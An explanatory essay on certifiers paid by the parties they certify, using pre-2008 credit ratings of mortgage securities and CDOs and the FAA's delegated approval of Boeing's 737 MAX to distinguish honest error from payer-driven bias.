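# Certifiers paid by those they certify: credit ratings, Boeing's delegated aircraft approvals and AI audits

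## Certifiers, payers and the question of honest error

A certifier is a person or body whose favourable finding other people rely on. Credit rating agencies certify bonds, aviation authorities certify aircraft, and a few outside evaluators now examine AI systems for the companies that build them. The certifier often depends for money, employment or access on the party that wants the certificate, which this section calls the payer. When a certified product fails, the question is whether the certifier made a mistake it would have made for anyone or found what the payer wanted it to find.

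### Why people rely on certificates, and who pays

Buyers rely on certificates because checking for themselves costs too much. The legal scholar Lynch (2009) notes in *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted* that one mortgage bond may draw on thousands of home loans, and that a second security may pool as many as 200 such bonds. A rating agency can do the analysis once for all buyers, and it can see documents that the seller does not publish. Small investors rely on ratings most, but large ones use them too. In a 1998 survey of 205 institutions that Lynch cites, the average answer was 4.19 on a scale from 1 (we rely entirely on our own analysis) to 7 (we rely primarily on the agencies), and nobody answered 1. US rules also barred or discouraged many institutions from holding securities below a set grade, so some buyers needed the grade whether or not they believed it.

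An airline passenger is in a worse position because she cannot inspect flight-control software and has no prospectus to read. She therefore relies on the state's approval of the design, usually without knowing that the approval exists.

Until the mid-1970s, American rating agencies sold their ratings to the investors who relied on them. Lynch describes how that changed. After the railroad company Penn Central defaulted on $82 million of debt in 1970, investors began to insist that new securities carry a rating, so the companies and banks selling them (the issuers) now needed one. Meanwhile, copying had become cheap, so ratings leaked to people who had not subscribed, and securities had become more complicated, so each rating cost more to produce. The agencies started to charge the issuers, who supplied roughly 80 to 90 percent of the agencies' revenue by the 2000s.

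The copying problem applies to certificates in general, because a certificate is most useful when everybody knows about it, and then nobody has to buy it. The seller will still pay, because it gains from the publicity, and it also holds the documents the certifier needs. An aircraft maker is in much the same position. It has the design data and a strong interest in approval, while its millions of passengers will never jointly hire an inspector. Taxpayers can fund inspection instead, and for aircraft they partly do, but there are few government inspectors and the manufacturer's engineers know the design better.

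Defenders of issuer-paid ratings argued that an agency whose grades proved unreliable would lose investors' trust, and issuers would then have no reason to pay for its grades. Lynch thinks this argument is overstated. Concern for its reputation restrains an agency only when the expected damage exceeds the extra profit, and investors may notice only the grossest inaccuracies because a rating is a forecast of an uncertain future.

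### The two cases

A credit rating is a letter grade for the likelihood that a borrower will pay in full and on time. Standard & Poor's (S&P) ratings run from AAA down to D, for default. In the years before 2008, the three large American agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, gave high grades to many residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS), which are bonds paid from a pool of home loans, and to collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pool other debts, often the lower-rated slices of RMBS. By 2006, about half of new US mortgages were riskier "nonprime" loans. House prices then fell, borrowers defaulted, and in 2007 and 2008 the agencies downgraded securities that investors had bought as safe. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created in 2009, concluded that nobody could have sold the securities at the heart of the crisis without the agencies' "seal of approval"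 (passage reprinted by the finance blog Calculated Risk, 2011). A majority of the commissioners reached this conclusion, and four dissented from the report, which Rusch summarizes in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*.

A type certificate is an aviation authority's approval of an aircraft design. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues the certificate, but it authorizes employees of the manufacturer to make many of the findings on which the approval is based. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, and on 10 March 2019, one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. All 346 people aboard the two aircraft died. On both flights, a control system acting on readings from a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed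 the nose down. Authorities around the world grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash.

When a Senate subcommittee blamed the credit rating agencies in 2011, S&P replied that it had failed, "like many others", to predict how fast and how far the housing market would fall, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*. Senator Carl Levin, who led the investigation, said that the agencies had let Wall Street affect their analysis, and that "they did it for the money". In his statement, which the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee published, he cited the three agencies' combined revenue, which rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007. That growth is consistent with either explanation, because issuers were selling far more securities and an honest agency would also have earned more.

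### A counterfactual test

What would decide between them is a comparison with something that did not happen. Would the finding have been the same if the certifier had not depended on this payer? The terms follow from that test:

- **Honest error** is a wrong finding that the certifier would have made whoever the payer was.
- **Bending** is a finding more favourable than it would have been without dependence on the payer. It covers both indifference and knowing inflation.
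- **Indifference** is failing to look for a problem, or to act on signs of one, because doing so would cost the certifier or its payer.
- **Knowing inflation** is issuing a finding that the certifier believes to be too favourable.

An agency that skimped on checking to save wages made honest errors in this sense, however poor its work, if it would have skimped just as much for any other payer. A failure to look counts as bending only if the certifier was deterred by a risk that came from its dependence on the payer, such as lost business or a stalled career.

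Both things can be present in one finding. Let $T$ be the true risk of default, $R_p$ the estimate that the certifier published, and $R_0$ the estimate that it would have published with the same staff, budget and information but no dependence on the payer. Then

$$T - R_p = (T - R_0) + (R_0 - R_p)$$

where the first bracket is honest error and the second is bending. Take some invented numbers. The true risk is 10 percent, an independent version of the agency would have said 4 percent, and the actual agency said 3 percent. The published figure is seven points too low, of which six are honest error and one is bending. An email in which an analyst admits to shaving the estimate would be real evidence of bending, and it would explain a seventh of the error. (That one point could still matter a great deal, if it carried the security over the line between two grades.)

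Nobody can observe $R_0$. The rating the agency would have given if investors had paid is not equivalent, because that arrangement changes more than the dependence. Subscriptions no longer covered the cost of analysing complex securities, as Lynch notes, so an investor-paid agency might have employed fewer analysts and made more honest errors. Investors who could hold only highly rated securities also had their own reasons to welcome a generous grade.

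### Why sincerity does not settle it

If every analyst who signed an inaccurate rating sincerely believed it, none of them knowingly inflated it. They could still have been indifferent to its accuracy, because people tend to check unwelcome results harder than welcome ones. An analyst whose model gives a valued client a poor grade rechecks the inputs, perhaps finds a real mistake, and corrects it. When the model gives a good grade, the analyst issues it without the same check, so its mistakes remain. The grades then favour the client even though the analyst never lied.

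A firm's findings can also shift in the payer's favour through the way managers assign work. If ten analysts honestly disagree about how risky mortgages are, a manager might give the mortgage work to the five more lenient ones because issuers complain about the others. Each analyst believes the ratings they sign, so an investigator looking for a liar won't find one, even though the firm's ratings now favour the issuers.

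An analyst's cynicism is weaker evidence of bias toward issuers than it seems, because an analyst may despise the agency's method and still apply it exactly as an agency with no ties to issuers would.

Failures to investigate are the hardest to classify. Lynch lists poor due diligence and thin resources, alongside good-faith mistakes, among the causes of error that arise independently of "capture" by issuers. But he also describes a lack of probing as one way the conflict of interest can work. An agency's failure to open a loan file could be an example of either. No law required the agencies to verify what issuers told them, so the omission broke no rule, and its cause can't be inferred from the omission alone. One has to know why the agency didn't open the file, and whether it would have done so if someone else had been paying.

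### What each explanation predicts

Since $R_0$ is out of reach, the evidence has to come from patterns that the two explanations would produce.

| | Honest error | Bending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of errors | Too strict as well as too lenient | In the payer's favour |
| Who else was wrong | People with nothing at stake who had the same facts | Mainly certifiers who depended on the payer |
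| Importance of the payer | Makes no difference | Errors grow with the payer's business |
| Change of payer | Makes no difference | Leniency shrinks once the dependence goes |

Honest errors fall in both directions only if they are independent of one another. An agency that applied one over-optimistic forecast of house prices to a thousand securities would grade all thousand too high, even without any influence from the issuers, and statistically this would count as one error. When a certifier is too strict, the error is also harder to see, because no disaster follows and nobody investigates. An issuer who dislikes one agency's provisional grade can publish another agency's, and an aircraft maker who receives an adverse finding changes the design.

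S&P's defence that it erred "like many others" relies on the prediction that disinterested people would share an honest error. Many people did share this one. Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs* quotes testimony to the crisis inquiry by Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. She said that many regulators, including the SEC, had assumed AAA securities would remain liquid. Issuers did not pay the SEC, but the regulators had started from the AAA grade, so their mistake largely repeated the agencies' own and gives S&P's defence little support. An equally optimistic forecast from someone who had studied the mortgages without looking at the ratings would support it much more.

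For ratings, the clearest test seems to be whether agencies were more lenient with their most important payers, because they charged a percentage of the size of the issue. Lynch expects the strongest pressure to come from issuers who sell large amounts or sell often. S&P countered that no single issuer supplied more than 2 percent of its rating revenue. Lynch replies that every issuer wanted a high grade and could leave, so an agency that was strict with all of them risked losing many small customers at once. If Lynch is right, an agency might loosen its criteria for everybody, and comparing large issuers with small ones would miss most of the leniency. Finding that large issuers got easier treatment would therefore be stronger evidence of bias than finding no difference would be evidence against it.

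A change of payer comes closest to showing how a certifier would have judged if someone else had paid, provided that little else changes at the same time. Usually much else does change. When the credit rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers in the 1970s, for example, securities were also becoming more complicated.

These patterns can show that findings are skewed, but not whether the certifier was indifferent to their accuracy or knowingly inflated them, since both skew findings in the same direction. Telling the two apart requires records of what the certifier knew when it signed.

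### Fees and salaries

The two cases differ in how the payer's money reached the certifier. Rating agencies earned fees from issuers who could go elsewhere, so an agency risked losing business to a rival if it was strict and could hope to gain some if it was lenient. This affected individual analysts indirectly, through their pay. They earned a salary plus a bonus, and SEC examiners found that the bonus depended partly on the firm's success.

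Only the FAA could issue the American certificate, so Boeing had no rival certifier to turn to, and the engineers who made findings on the FAA's behalf could not win market share by being lenient. But Boeing paid their salaries and was the only applicant whose aircraft they certified, so an engineer who displeased it had no other client to fall back on. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, which an outside-led panel completed in February 2024 after more than 250 interviews, shows that this dependence has persisted. FAA rules require these employees, over 1,000 of them at Boeing, to act independently of the company when they act for the agency, and Boeing reorganized their management in 2021 to protect that independence. The panel judged the new structure better but still saw opportunities for retaliation, particularly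 through salaries and furlough rankings. Its findings concern Boeing some years after the 737 MAX approval, and they establish that the employees were exposed to pressure but not that any of them altered a finding.

The difference also determines what evidence is available. The rating agencies graded thousands of securities for many issuers, so researchers can compare grades across payers and over time. The Boeing case involves one payer and one aircraft, so researchers have nothing to compare within it and must rely on documents, testimony and comparisons with other inspectors.

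The payers' interests also differed. A bank that sold a mortgage security passed much of the risk to the buyer, though several banks kept large holdings and lost heavily on them. Boeing remained answerable for its aircraft for decades and stood to lose enormously from a crash, so in the long run it needed its certifiers to be right, even while its managers wanted approval on time and at low cost. That makes it hard to believe that Boeing's certifiers knowingly passed an aircraft they expected to crash, and much easier to believe that someone near a deadline left a doubtful assumption unexamined.

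## How a mortgage security was rated and who paid

A rating agency had much less to lose from a bad bond than Boeing had from a bad aircraft. The size of the difference depended on why issuers bought ratings.

### Why issuers began to pay

Before the stock market crash of 1929, the rating agencies made their money from investors' subscriptions. They did a poor job of predicting the fall in bond prices, and their business then stagnated for decades, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), the report of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The report dates the switch to charging issuers to 1970. Moody's began charging companies for bond ratings that year, but S&P did not do so until 1974.

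Cheap photocopying explains only part of the switch to charging issuers. A grade is at most a few characters long, and a subscriber could always have passed it on by telephone, so the photocopier probably mattered more for the reports behind the grades. The Penn Central default better explains why issuers agreed to pay. A company has no reason to buy a grade that nobody demands, and the default frightened investors into demanding grades in the same year that Moody's started charging issuers for them.

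Regulation probably didn't start issuer payment, though a rival explanation is that regulators created the demand for ratings by writing them into their rules. The timing doesn't fit very well. US bank regulators had barred banks from buying low-rated bonds as early as the 1930s, but issuers did not start paying then. When the SEC tied brokers' capital requirements to ratings in 1975, partly in response to the Penn Central losses, the big agencies had already switched to charging issuers. Regulation did make ratings much more valuable to issuers afterwards. Because the SEC recognized only a few agencies' ratings for the capital rule, it also protected those agencies from new competitors.

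### A grade as a permit

By the 2000s, federal law limited how much debt below "investment grade" (BBB- or better on S&P's scale) a bank could hold, and sometimes required extra capital against it. SEC rules restricted money market funds to high-quality securities and let brokers hold less capital against well-rated bonds. Pension funds and insurers faced similar limits, some legal and some self-imposed. Lynch notes that institutional investors such as these bought the vast majority of mortgage securities and CDOs.

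An insurer that may not buy junk bonds (rated BB or lower) has to choose a BBB bond over a BB bond paying the same interest, even if it thinks the BB bond is safer. The higher grade is therefore valuable to the issuer even if it is wrong. Coffee (2008), a law professor, called such grades "regulatory licenses" in testimony to the Senate banking committee and argued that issuers would keep buying them even if everyone knew they were inflated.

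This argument has limits, because a buyer who distrusts a grade can demand more interest, which makes the rating worth less to the issuer that paid for it.

AAA mortgage securities paid more interest than other AAA debt, which suggests that investors partly discounted the rating. But the extra interest also attracted fund managers who had to hold AAA debt and wanted the highest return the rules allowed. Coffee's argument weakens the claim that fear for its reputation would keep an agency honest, because an agency that lost investors' trust would still keep some of its business.

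The agencies also had little to fear from the courts. They had gotten investors' lawsuits dismissed by arguing that ratings were opinions protected by the First Amendment. In its standard disclaimer, S&P told users not to rely on a rating when making an investment decision, although federal rules required many of them to do so.

The Senate subcommittee charged in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* that these rules pressured the agencies to inflate their ratings. An agency paid by investors would have faced some of that pressure too, since regulated investors also wanted high-yielding securities that they were allowed to hold.

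### From loan data to a published grade

In an invented example, an investment bank, the arranger, wants to sell securities backed by a $1 billion pool of 4,000 subprime loans (loans to borrowers with flawed credit histories). It wants as many of the securities as possible to be rated AAA, because buyers of AAA debt accept the lowest interest. The bank sends the rating agency a spreadsheet, known as a loan tape, that lists each loan's size and type, its ratio to the home's value, the home's location and the borrower's credit score. It also proposes how to divide the pool into tranches, with $780 million to be rated AAA.

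The lower tranches protect the AAA tranche by absorbing losses first. Arrangers usually added a further cushion by promising investors less than the loans were expected to bring in.

The agency read the proposal and offered comments before it ran its model. Jerome Fons, who managed credit policy at Moody's until August 2007, testified that issuers invited agencies to preview the loans and give preliminary views, according to WatersTechnology's *'Issuer-Pays' Rating Model Draws Fire*. This gave an arranger a way to learn an agency's rough view of the deal before committing to that agency.

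An analyst then fed the loan tape into a model, which Moody's called M3 and S&P called LEVELS. The model used records of past mortgages to estimate how often loans of each kind would end in foreclosure and how much each foreclosure would cost. In simplified form, the expected loss on the pool is

$$L = \sum_i B_i \, p_i \, s_i$$

where $B_i$ is the balance of loan $i$, $p_i$ its chance of foreclosure and $s_i$ the share of the balance lost if that happens. A $250,000 loan with a 10 percent chance of foreclosure and a 40 percent loss adds $10,000. The cushion below a AAA tranche has to be much larger than the expected loss, because the tranche is supposed to survive bad times as well as average ones.

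Suppose the rating model requires a 30 percent cushion, so only $700 million of a $1 billion pool can be rated AAA. If the loans lose 12 percent of their value, the lower tranches absorb the entire loss. If the loans lose 35 percent, the lower tranches lose everything and the AAA holders lose $50 million, or about 7 percent of their money.

All this assumes that the loan tape is accurate, but Darcy's *Credit Rating Agencies and the Credit Crisis* (2009) reports that the agencies did not verify what issuers told them. The data were also getting worse. The paper reports that the share of subprime borrowers who could not verify their income, employment or other credit details rose from 28.5 percent in 2001 to nearly 51 percent in 2006. Some mortgage brokers allegedly submitted false information.

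An agency could have allowed for this without examining any loan files, by marking down pools from careless lenders. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, Moody's added an assessment of lenders and of the firms that collected the payments to its M3 process only in December 2006. S&P published criteria for judging lenders in November 2008, after the market had collapsed.

The agencies had long taken company officials at their word when rating ordinary corporate bonds, before they did the same with the arrangers of mortgage securities. This is some evidence that trusting the arrangers was an honest error rather than a favour to them. But a public company's accounts have at least been audited, while the mortgage data had no comparable check. Issuers also paid for the corporate ratings, so the older practice can't show how an agency would have behaved if investors had been paying.

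### Negotiation, committee and surveillance

The arranger in the example wants $780 million of AAA securities, but only $700 million qualifies under the model. The arranger can swap out the riskiest loans, add to the cushion or settle for a smaller AAA tranche. These changes don't compromise the rating, because they make the deal meet the standard. But the arranger can also press the analyst to assume smaller losses on some type of loan. If the analyst agrees without a good reason, the analyst has lowered the standard for this deal.

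Documents obtained by the subcommittee show that analysts and bankers often negotiated over how particular features would affect a tranche's rating. Investors could not tell from a published AAA whether changes to the deal or changes to the analyst's assumptions had produced it. Finding out would require the successive versions of both.

Gallagher, testifying for the SEC to a House committee, said that each of the three rating agencies had policies restricting analysts from taking part in fee discussions with issuers. But an analyst who didn't know the fee could still know that the arranger could take its business to another agency.

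The analyst also checked whether the loans would bring in enough cash to pay each tranche and whether the legal documents matched the structure in the model. A committee of other analysts and managers then voted on the recommended ratings. The agency published the ratings if the arranger accepted them. Otherwise, the arranger could appeal. The process typically took several weeks.

Analysts had little time for each deal. Moody's had about 25 RMBS analysts in 2007 and had rated more than 1,200 pools the year before, or roughly 48 per analyst. S&P had about 90 analysts for some 1,600 pools, or about 18 each. The agencies could have afforded more people, since their operating margins averaged 53 percent from 2000 to 2007. Issuers paid both firms, so the gap between them suggests that issuer payment alone did not determine how thinly an agency staffed its mortgage work.

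Each month after the agency published a rating, automated tools flagged securities whose loans were performing badly, and surveillance analysts decided whether to propose a downgrade. This was the agency's first chance to compare the loan tape with what borrowers actually paid. S&P had about 20 people monitoring RMBS in 2007. It had rated more than 5,500 pools since 2004, or about 275 per person, not counting any older pools.

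### Rating a CDO

An arranger could then buy the BBB tranches of 100 such pools, put them into a CDO and divide the payments into tranches again. If only a few of the 100 failed, the CDO's lower tranches would absorb the loss, so the agency could rate the top tranche AAA even though every asset behind it was rated BBB.

The agencies' CDO analysts used the existing grade of each asset and did not re-examine the underlying mortgages. Their models combined these grades with assumptions about matters such as how likely the assets were to fail together, then simulated many possible outcomes. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* states that neither Moody's model nor S&P's re-analysed the mortgage securities inside a CDO. The analysts then reviewed the cash flows and legal structure and took the ratings to a committee, much as they did for an RMBS.

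The data that the CDO analysts accepted without checking therefore included their own firm's RMBS ratings. If the firm had inflated those ratings, the analysts would have passed the inflation on even if they felt no pressure.

### What the agencies earned

An agency's fee did not depend on the grade, but the agency normally collected the fee only if the arranger accepted the grade and the agency issued the rating. If the arranger took the deal elsewhere, the agency sometimes got a smaller break-up fee for its work and otherwise earned nothing.

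For a corporate bond, the agencies usually charged a few hundredths of a percent of the amount borrowed. At 0.04 percent, a $300 million bond would bring in $120,000. At the height of the market, S&P generally charged $40,000 to $135,000 to rate an RMBS and $30,000 to $750,000 to rate a CDO, plus $5,000 to $50,000 for surveillance. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* takes these figures from S&P's own fee schedules, and draws the following totals from what the two agencies told the SEC:

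| | 2002 | 2006 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P: RMBS pools | about 700 | over 1,600 |
| S&P: mortgage-related CDOs | 34 | over 340 |
| S&P: revenue from both | over $64 million | over $265 million |
| Moody's: RMBS pools | about 540 | over 1,200 |
| Moody's: CDOs | 45 | over 360 |
| Moody's: revenue | over $61 million (RMBS only) | over $260 million |

Moody's revenue figures overstate its growth because the 2002 figure leaves out CDOs. S&P's average revenue per deal rose from about $87,000 in 2002 to about $137,000 in 2006. The shift towards CDOs could explain that rise without any increase in prices, if the average CDO brought in several hundred thousand dollars. Structured finance, which covers RMBS, CDOs and similar securities, grew from 36 percent of S&P's ratings revenue in 2002 to 49 percent in 2007.

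### A small number of arrangers

A few banks supplied most of the rating agencies' mortgage business. SEC staff examined a sample of 642 subprime RMBS deals and found that 12 of the 22 arrangers had underwritten 80 percent of them, the finance magazine CFO reported. Those 12 averaged about 43 deals each. One of these arrangers could withhold the fees on dozens of deals if it disliked a rating, whereas a company that disliked its rating could withhold the fee on its next bond.

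S&P's statement that no issuer supplied more than 2 percent of its rating revenue is consistent with this, because that revenue included fees for rating company bonds and everything else S&P rated. The managers of the mortgage groups depended on far fewer customers than the firm as a whole did.

The SEC staff also noted that arrangers of mortgage securities had substantial influence over the choice of rating agencies and could adjust a deal to reach a desired rating more easily than other issuers could. An industrial company, for example, can't replace its factories to get a better rating. Darcy reports that the prevailing view before the crisis was that issuer payment had not compromised ratings, but argues that the concentration of customers and the rating process made the conflict worse for mortgage securities.

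The agencies also had bargaining power, since three of them issued almost 99 percent of outstanding ratings. If all three had held to a strict standard, arrangers would have had almost no other agencies to turn to. But issuers usually wanted only two ratings, so an arranger could do without any one of the three, and each agency had to decide on its own whether to be strict.

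## How sincere modelling errors could produce bad ratings

Mortgage securities would have been hard to grade even for an agency with no customers to lose. Dividing a pool of loans into tranches can magnify a mistake about the loans, and pooling and dividing those tranches again, as a CDO does, can magnify it further. An analyst who was slightly wrong about mortgages could therefore be badly wrong about a CDO. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains this with two one-dollar bonds.

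### Two bonds and two tranches

Each bond has a 10 percent chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1. An arranger pools the two bonds and sells two tranches that each promise $1. The junior tranche takes the first dollar of losses, so it fails if either bond defaults, while the senior tranche fails only if both default.

How often both default depends on the default correlation, which measures how strongly the bonds tend to default together. At 0, the fate of one bond has no bearing on the other. At 1, either both default or neither does. If each bond defaults with probability $p$ and the correlation is $\rho$, the senior tranche fails with probability

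$$p^2 + \rho \, p(1-p)$$

With $p$ at 10 percent, this gives:

| Default correlation | Senior tranche fails | Junior tranche fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

If defaults are independent, the senior tranche, which makes up half of the pool, is ten times safer than the bonds in the pool. A correlation of just 0.1 between defaults nearly doubles the tranche's risk.

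The two probabilities in each row add up to 20 percent because correlation moves losses between the tranches without changing the average loss on the pool. An agency could therefore forecast average losses correctly for years and still have the correlation wrong, and it would find out only when many borrowers defaulted at once. Coval and colleagues note that the agencies had also built their expertise by assessing company bonds one at a time, so they had never needed to know how likely borrowers were to default together.

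### Adding a second layer

Suppose the arranger has two such pairs of bonds and all four bonds are independent. Each pair's junior tranche has a 19 percent probability of failing. The arranger pools the two junior tranches and divides the payments again, so that the new senior tranche fails only if both junior tranches fail, which has a probability of 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.61 percent. The new senior tranche is much safer than the bonds, even though it was made from two tranches that were each riskier than the bonds.

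But if the bonds really default 20 percent of the time, each junior tranche has a 36 percent chance of failing and the new senior tranche has a 12.96 percent chance. By underestimating the bonds' risk by a factor of 2, the agency underestimated the new senior tranche's risk by a factor of 3.6.

The error grows because the senior tranche fails only when two things go wrong together, so the agency multiplies one underestimate by another. The junior tranches add nothing to the error themselves, since their risk slightly less than doubles. Middle tranches do add to it, and the BBB tranches that went into CDOs were middle tranches. Coval and colleagues also describe a pool of three independent bonds whose middle tranche fails if at least two of them default. Extending that example by one layer gives:

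| | If bonds default 10% of the time | If bonds default 20% of the time | Risk multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One bond | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| Middle tranche of three bonds | 2.8% | 10.4% | 3.7 |
| Senior tranche of two such middle tranches | 0.08% | 1.08% | about 14 |

All this still assumes that the pools fail independently. If they always failed together, the second layer would give no protection, and the last tranche would be as risky as the middle tranches inside it.

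Coval and colleagues also simulated a more realistic CDO. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds, gave each bond a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years, and set the correlation at 0.2 within a pool and at zero between pools. They took the tranche of each pool that absorbs losses between 6 and 12 percent, combined the 40 tranches in a second CDO, and divided it into tranches at the same points. The second CDO's middle tranche qualified for a AAA rating, based on the default rates that the rating agency Fitch had recorded for company bonds.

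Raising the bonds' chance of default from 5 to 7.5 percent left the bonds in the BB range but dropped the AAA tranche to the BBB range. At 10 percent, that tranche lost half its expected value and fell below the lowest rating. The senior tranche of an original pool lost only 0.01 percent of its expected value. The example does not describe any particular market, but it shows that a small error in an agency's estimate of default risk could produce a badly wrong rating.

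Even an agency whose default estimates were right on average would have rated these securities too generously. Suppose it thinks the bonds are equally likely to have a default rate of 5 or 15 percent, and uses the average, 10 percent. It would then put the risk of the last tranche in the table above at 0.08 percent. The true risk is about 0.005 percent if the rate is 5 percent and 0.37 percent if it is 15, which averages to 0.19 percent, more than twice the agency's figure. So errors that all favour the issuers are weaker evidence that an agency bent its ratings to please them when the securities are senior CDO tranches than when they are ordinary bonds.

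The agencies could have allowed for this by treating the default rate itself as uncertain, a standard statistical technique that Coval and colleagues recommend. They would then have awarded far fewer AAA ratings. Omitting the technique therefore suited the arrangers, although that doesn't establish why the agencies omitted it.

### The assumption about house prices

A homeowner who can't keep up the payments can sell or refinance as long as the house is worth more than the loan. When prices fall, more of these homeowners default, lenders recover less from each foreclosure, and many borrowers are affected at once. An agency that was too optimistic about house prices would therefore have underestimated the default rate, the loss per default and the correlation between defaults. Coval and colleagues find that all three turned out worse for investors than expected. One sincere mistake about house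 prices is enough to explain these three errors, even though they look suspicious because they all favoured the issuers.

The data available at the time encouraged that mistake. Large-scale subprime lending was recent, so the agencies had few records of how such loans performed in bad times, and the records they did have looked good. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, counted a securitized loan as a failure if the borrower was at least 60 days behind two years after taking it out. Only 10 percent of the 2005 loans made with little or no documentation had failed by 2007. Even borrowers with credit scores below 620 avoided failure on more than 80 percent of the loans they took out between 2000 and 2005. Some of them had presumably refinanced or sold while house prices were rising, so their record was a poor guide to what would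 happen when prices fell.

People in the CDO market drew a similarly unlucky lesson. Some early CDOs that mixed mortgage tranches with car-loan and credit-card debt performed badly in the early 2000s. Foote and colleagues report that many people blamed the car loans and credit cards, and that subprime mortgage tranches then came to dominate CDOs. This made CDOs depend even more on house prices.

In a conference call on 22 March 2007, Fitch's staff said their model assumed that house prices would keep rising by a low or middle single-digit percentage each year, as they had for the past 50 years. If prices stayed flat for a long time, they said, the model would start to break down. If prices fell by 1 to 2 percent for an extended period, it would break down completely, and the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches. This account of the call, reprinted by Coval and colleagues, is by Robert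 Rodriguez, who ran the investment firm First Pacific Advisors and whose associate asked the questions.

The staff answered frankly, which counts against the idea that they were hiding a known flaw, and fifty years of rising prices is a reasonable basis for a forecast. But they evidently knew that a small, lasting fall in prices could damage their highest ratings, and house prices had been falling since the year before the call. An agency could sincerely have expected prices to keep rising in 2004, but it is harder to see why Fitch still relied on that assumption in March 2007. Large organizations are often slow to revise their models, whoever pays them, but revising this one would also have cost Fitch business.

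Who pays a rating agency can affect how quickly it finds an honest mistake. In May 2008, Moody's acknowledged that a software bug had led it to give AAA ratings to billions of dollars of structured securities. The bug could have been entirely unintentional. But if it had wrongly lowered ratings instead, issuers would have complained and Moody's would probably have found it sooner. Issuers had no reason to complain about undeserved AAA ratings, though investors might have if they had been the customers.

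### Who else was optimistic

Testing S&P's claim that it had erred "like many others" requires evidence from people who formed their views without relying on ratings. One source is what people in the industry did with their own homes, because people don't usually consult bond ratings before buying a second house.

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, traced the home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers who issued or invested in mortgage securities. They took the managers' names from the registration list of the securitization industry's largest conference in 2006. Mid-level managers seemed most likely to know of a coming crash, since they bought, sold and priced the securities. For comparison, they also traced the home purchases and sales of 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialize in real estate.

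If they did know, they should have sold homes before the crash, or at least avoided buying more. Instead, they increased their exposure to housing between 2004 and 2006, mainly by buying second homes and moving to more expensive ones. The difference was larger in Southern California, where the boom was more extreme, than around New York. Over the decade, they did significantly worse on their homes than the stock analysts and lawyers.

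Big bonuses might have led the managers to buy houses despite private doubts. The comparison with stock analysts partly addresses this, because analysts worked at similar firms and probably had good years too. Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the managers bought cheaply relative to their incomes, as people who expected their bonuses to disappear would. They found little sign of it, though their income data were noisy. They could not see whether anyone had hedged, such as by betting against homebuilders' shares.

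This is good evidence against the view that the whole industry saw the crash coming, but it is weaker evidence about the agencies, because the sample covers issuers and investors rather than rating analysts. The managers were also buying their own homes, and someone can be confident about prices in their neighbourhood while doubting that subprime borrowers will repay.

The honest-error explanation also has to account for why the managers did worse than the lawyers, since a general mistake should have affected both groups about equally. Perhaps optimists were more likely to go into securitization, or perhaps people whose bonuses depended on rising house prices found it easier to believe prices would rise. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that bad incentives may themselves cause unawareness and that their tests can't separate this from other causes. The same could have happened at a rating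 agency, with analysts sincerely believing in rising prices because the belief was convenient and nobody had a reason to question it. That would be indifference, and the analysts' own house purchases would not reveal it.

Foote and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Boston and Atlanta, make a broader case for shared error. They reject the story that insiders deceived ignorant outsiders. Issuers gave buyers a great deal of information about the loans, and buyers used it to measure the risks accurately. The economists argue that buyers instead misjudged the future of house prices. The insiders also kept much of the risk, and their losses nearly brought down the financial system in 2008.

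But banks had another reason to hold AAA securities. Coval and colleagues point out that these required only half as much capital as other investment-grade securities, so a bank might keep them even if it had little faith in the rating.

Foote and colleagues argue that a new wave of optimism about house prices more easily explains why the disaster came when it did than long-standing mortgage practices do. Lenders had been selling their loans to outside investors for decades, and by 1990 roughly a third of the loans insured by the mortgage agency Fannie Mae had little or no documentation. One could argue that payment by issuers doesn't easily explain the timing either, since issuers had been paying for ratings for more than 30 years.

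But the agencies had since come to depend much more on a few banks. A payment arrangement that did little harm when their customers were thousands of industrial companies might do much more harm when their customers were a dozen banks.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a brief comment on the paper, objects that mortgage regulators are still to blame even if many other investors judged no better. The same objection can be made against rating agencies, since investors listened to them because they were expected to know more than other people.

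### Losses on RMBS and on CDOs

Foote and colleagues observe that the top tranches of mortgage securities did much better than the top tranches of CDOs, although both depended on subprime mortgages and the same investment banks built them. The way tranches absorb losses can explain a large gap between them.

The AAA tranche of the earlier $1 billion pool has a 30 percent cushion below it. If the pool's BBB tranche bears the losses between 8 and 10 percent, a 7 percent loss on the loans leaves it untouched and a 12 percent loss makes it worthless, while the AAA tranche loses nothing in either case. A CDO that holds the BBB tranches of 100 such pools would receive nothing if every pool lost 12 percent, so its own AAA tranche would be worthless too.

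Something like this happened to the BBB tranches. A market index of 20 BBB-rated subprime securities from around the start of 2007 traded as high as 98 cents on the dollar, but had fallen to about 5 cents by August 2008. Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 AAA tranches in mortgage and similar CDOs in 2007, and agencies later cut 27 of them to junk, Coval and colleagues report.

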